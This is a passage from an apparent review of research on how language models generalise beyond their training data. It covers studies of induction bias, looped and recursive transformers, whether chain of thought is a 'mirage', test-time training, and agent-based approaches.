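score = γ + (1 − γ) / (1 + exp(α(L − β)))

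Here γ is the score from guessing, β is the loss at which the score is halfway between γ and 1, and α sets the steepness. Across 16 benchmarks in six domains, the mean squared error was 0.0015, a typical error of about four percentage points. The relation also held when the training mixture changed.

Sun and colleagues call these texts out-of-distribution because they do not come from the training data. But the texts are based on public web pages and the benchmarks' subject matter, so models may have trained on similar material. A low loss on them is good evidence that a model knows a field, but weaker evidence that it can handle something new.

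### Transformers and recurrent networks

Architecture matters more when a model has to track a changing state, such as the position in a chess game. A transformer can look back at all the earlier moves whenever it needs the current position. A recurrent network keeps only a fixed-size state as it reads, so it has to update the position after every move. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, call this tendency to update step by step an induction bias, by analogy with the induction step in a mathematical proof.

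Researchers trained models to add numbers and give the remainder after division by m. With m = 2, this is parity. Some models were trained on only the final answer. Others were trained to write all the running totals, also as remainders, after reading the input, as in an ordinary chain of thought. A third group was trained to give each running total as soon as it read the corresponding number. For the input 1, 1, 0, 1 with m = 2, the running totals are 1, 0, 0, 1.

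For each condition, Ebrahimi and colleagues searched for the smallest training set from which at least one of 15 runs learned the task. The table shows results for parity with training strings of 2 to 20 symbols. Accuracy at length 40 is for models trained on the most data available, and is scaled so that 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Training | Model | Examples needed | Accuracy at length 40 |
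|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | Transformer | Not learned | 0 |
| | LSTM | 64 | 1 |
| | Dense state-space model | 38 | 1 |
| Totals after the input | Transformer | 744 | 0 |
| | LSTM | 13,400 | 0 |
| | Dense state-space model | Not learned | 0 |
| Totals alongside the input | Transformer | About 2,000 | 0 |
| | LSTM | 2 | 1 |
| | Dense state-space model | 2 | 1 |

Recurrent networks did badly with an ordinary chain of thought, probably because they had to remember the whole input before writing the first total. They did best when they could write each total immediately. Two examples are enough for parity because each contains many correct updates.

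The transformers' failures at length 40 are, on their own, weak evidence of a difference between the architectures. The models were based on GPT-2, which uses absolute position encodings, so the later positions were untrained. The amount of data transformers needed within the training range is better evidence.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also measured whether learning one length helped with others:

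κ = (N₂ + N₃ + … + N_L) / N_joint

N₂ to N_L are the numbers of examples needed to train a separate model for each length, and N_joint is the number needed to train one model for all of them. If κ is above 1, the joint model needs less data than the separate models combined. For transformers that wrote a chain of thought with m = 5, κ was 0.28, so the joint model needed more than three times as much data as the separate models combined. High values of κ were associated with success on longer inputs.

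The dense state-space model updates its state by

hₜ = A(xₜ) hₜ₋₁

where hₜ is the state after token xₜ, and the token determines the whole matrix A(xₜ). For parity, a state of two numbers would be enough if a 1 swapped them and a 0 left them unchanged. Mamba's updates are more restricted, and it shared much less between lengths than the dense model did. This helps explain why Mamba and Llama could have such similar benchmark losses. They have similar weaknesses in state tracking, and ordinary benchmarks may rarely require it. The recurrent networks that track state well are also slower to train, which has limited their use.

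### Depth and looped transformers

The number of layers in a transformer limits how many sequential steps it can do in one pass. Petty and colleagues (2024) compared models with the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers. Deeper models generalised better to new combinations after fine-tuning, but the benefit of adding layers shrank quickly. Better next-word prediction did not fully account for the deeper models' advantage.

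A looped transformer gains depth by reusing its layers. In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, Fan, Du and colleagues (2024) let the number of passes grow with the length of the input. For parity, each pass can shift the string by one place and combine the next symbol with the result so far, so a string of 40 symbols takes 40 passes.

Training checks only the final answer. The model must give the right answer after five passes for a five-symbol string and after six for a six-symbol string, which encourages it to learn a single repeatable operation. Adding the original input back before every pass keeps the model from losing it. At test time, the model can stop at the pass where it is most confident in its answer.

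Fan and colleagues found that looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly, worked better on longer inputs than their baselines. Unlike chain-of-thought training, this method needs no examples of intermediate steps, but the training data must specify how many passes each problem needs. That number is easy to specify for parity but much harder for a question about law or history.

### Why can written steps help?

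Written steps also let a model do more computation in sequence, and they can divide a problem into parts that it already knows how to solve. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with 2n points that form either one ring or two rings of n points each. The model receives a shuffled list of connections and has to decide whether two points are in the same ring.

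Any n − 1 of the connections look the same in both cases, so a model has to combine at least n of them to get any information about the answer. Transformers with 10, 25 and 85 million parameters all needed steeply more training as n increased. The smallest model failed to learn the task within 100,000 training steps once n reached 7.

The task becomes easier if the model starts at one point and writes down each neighbour in turn, because each step then requires finding only one connection, whatever the size of the ring. But the model has to learn which steps to write. Abbe and colleagues prove, for a variant of the task, that space for intermediate steps is not enough if training never shows what to put there. Their proof assumes random starting weights, so it does not cover reinforcement learning on a pretrained model that has already seen many worked solutions.

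The format of the reasoning steps also affects generalisation. In one format, each new step depends only on the question and the previous step. Models trained this way to add numbers of up to 10 digits could add 18-digit numbers.

### Is chain of thought a mirage?

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, argue that a chain of thought mostly reproduces patterns from the training data and fails when the test differs even moderately. They trained models from scratch on two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end. Applied in that order, the operations turn APPLE into NCCYR and then CCYRN.

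When training included three of the four possible pairs of operations, the models got 100% of answers right on those pairs but only 0.01% on the fourth. On the fourth pair, they usually got the first step right and the second wrong. For example, a model asked to replace the letters twice could write NCCYR correctly but then move a letter, as in a pair from its training.

Conversely, models trained only to replace letters and then move one always got the right answer when asked to do these operations in the opposite order, but they wrote the wrong intermediate step. The order does not affect the final result, so the procedure they had learned still worked. This is good evidence that a plausible chain of thought may not describe the procedure the question asked for.

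Models trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five, often adding or removing letters to produce four. Changing the question's format by inserting, deleting or replacing tokens reduced accuracy. Models with 62,000 to three billion parameters behaved similarly, as did fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B.

These results come from very narrow training. With only two operations, a model trained without one pair never sees an operation follow itself. Pruthi and colleagues' step-by-step models handled new chains of ciphers well unless some neighbouring pairs were almost or entirely missing from training. Training on a single length also prevented generalisation in Zhou and colleagues' counting experiment. Poor coverage in training therefore explains both failures better than a general limit on chains of thought does.

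Zhao and colleagues also found that adding a share of about 0.015% of examples of the new pair let the model learn it quickly. They take this as further evidence that success depends on similar training data. The result is equally consistent with the model having already learned most of what it needed.

Their theoretical argument is a bound on the test loss:

R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + B √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

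R_train is the average training loss, B is the largest possible loss, Δ measures the difference between the training and test distributions on a scale from 0 to 1, n is the number of training examples and δ is the chance that the bound fails. If every test input lies outside the training support, Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2B, so it allows anything from perfect accuracy to complete failure and cannot show that reasoning must fail on new combinations.

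Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial tasks may not capture the variety of natural language, and that nobody can measure Δ for models with secret training data. Longer reasoning can help current reasoning models a great deal, but unevenly. In *Humanity's First Exam*, it made Gemini 4 Carbon far more consistent on mathematical and symbolic tasks but hardly helped on visual ones. None of these tasks were chosen for their distance from the training data, so the results are better evidence of reliability than of generalisation.

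### What should a model see while it reasons?

A chain of thought can also fail because the model attends to the wrong parts of it. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models that use an ordinary chain of thought with recursive models, which solve each subproblem in a separate context. To evaluate add(square(double(2)), 1), a recursive model can work out double(2) without seeing the rest of the expression, then return only the answer, 4.

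Both models were six-layer transformers trained on the same solutions to arithmetic expressions, with answers from 0 to 9. The table shows accuracy by solution length relative to the training limit of 595 tokens.

| Length relative to training limit | Ordinary chain of thought | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1–1.25 | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25–1.5 | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 2–2.5 | 10.6% | 98.6% |
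| Over 5 | 9.7% | 76.4% |

The ordinary model soon did no better than guessing among ten digits. Yang and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts. If the result of an inner step often equals the final answer in training, a model that sees the whole solution can learn to copy that result as its answer. A recursive model cannot use this shortcut when the inner step's result is hidden.

They prove a related result for a learner that picks the shortest rule consistent with its training data. If some rule that reads the whole solution is shorter than any rule that reads only the current subproblem, the learner will choose a rule that fails on at least one subproblem from its training data when that subproblem appears by itself. A transformer that reads everything could represent the correct rule, but training doesn't favour that rule.

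With enough data, the two approaches did about equally well on expressions like those in training, so an ordinary test would not have shown the difference. The recursive model's advantage also depends on training solutions that divide each problem correctly. Separate contexts do not help with a new kind of subproblem. Accuracy fell on the longest solutions partly because some subproblems were longer than any in training.

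### Updating the model during the test

Test-time training changes a model's weights during the test. In an early version for images, the model trained briefly on a task whose answer came from the test image, such as predicting how far the image had been rotated. A language model can instead train on the solved examples in its prompt. Another method adjusts a model to make its predictions on the new inputs more confident, but this can also make it more confident in a wrong answer.

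In their position paper on agents, Wang and colleagues accept that such methods can help with mild shifts, but argue that the methods cannot supply missing facts, such as the name of a new prime minister.

### Are agents the missing approach?

Wang and colleagues call this limit the parameter coverage ceiling. An input is beyond the ceiling if no practically reachable setting of the weights could handle it. They place two kinds of input there: questions that depend on unavailable information, and calculations that need more precision than a network can realistically learn, such as multiplying 20-digit numbers.

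The argument about missing information is convincing, but the one about calculation is only a sketch. A model might do a long multiplication by writing out the steps. Wang and colleagues count breaking a problem down this way as an agent's strategy, so the ceiling depends partly on their definition of an agent. They also acknowledge that their formal claim, that outside resources extend what a system can handle, is true by definition.

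Under their strict definition, an agent must diagnose how an input differs from its training data, choose between strategies, use an outside resource, and check the result, trying again if necessary. At least one of its strategies must update the model's weights. The coding agents that solved problems in esoteric languages would probably not qualify, even though their success is some of the best evidence for the approach.

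Wang and colleagues concede that agents introduce new errors, because a search can return the wrong document and mistakes can accumulate over many steps. But they argue that people can inspect a document or a tool's output, whereas a model answering from memory may be wrong without any visible sign.

Tools help most when the model can turn an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one, as the coding agents did with Python. Running code helped GPT-6 Astra much less on Pricope's chess problems. A program can search positions quickly, but the model must first correctly describe which earlier moves were possible.
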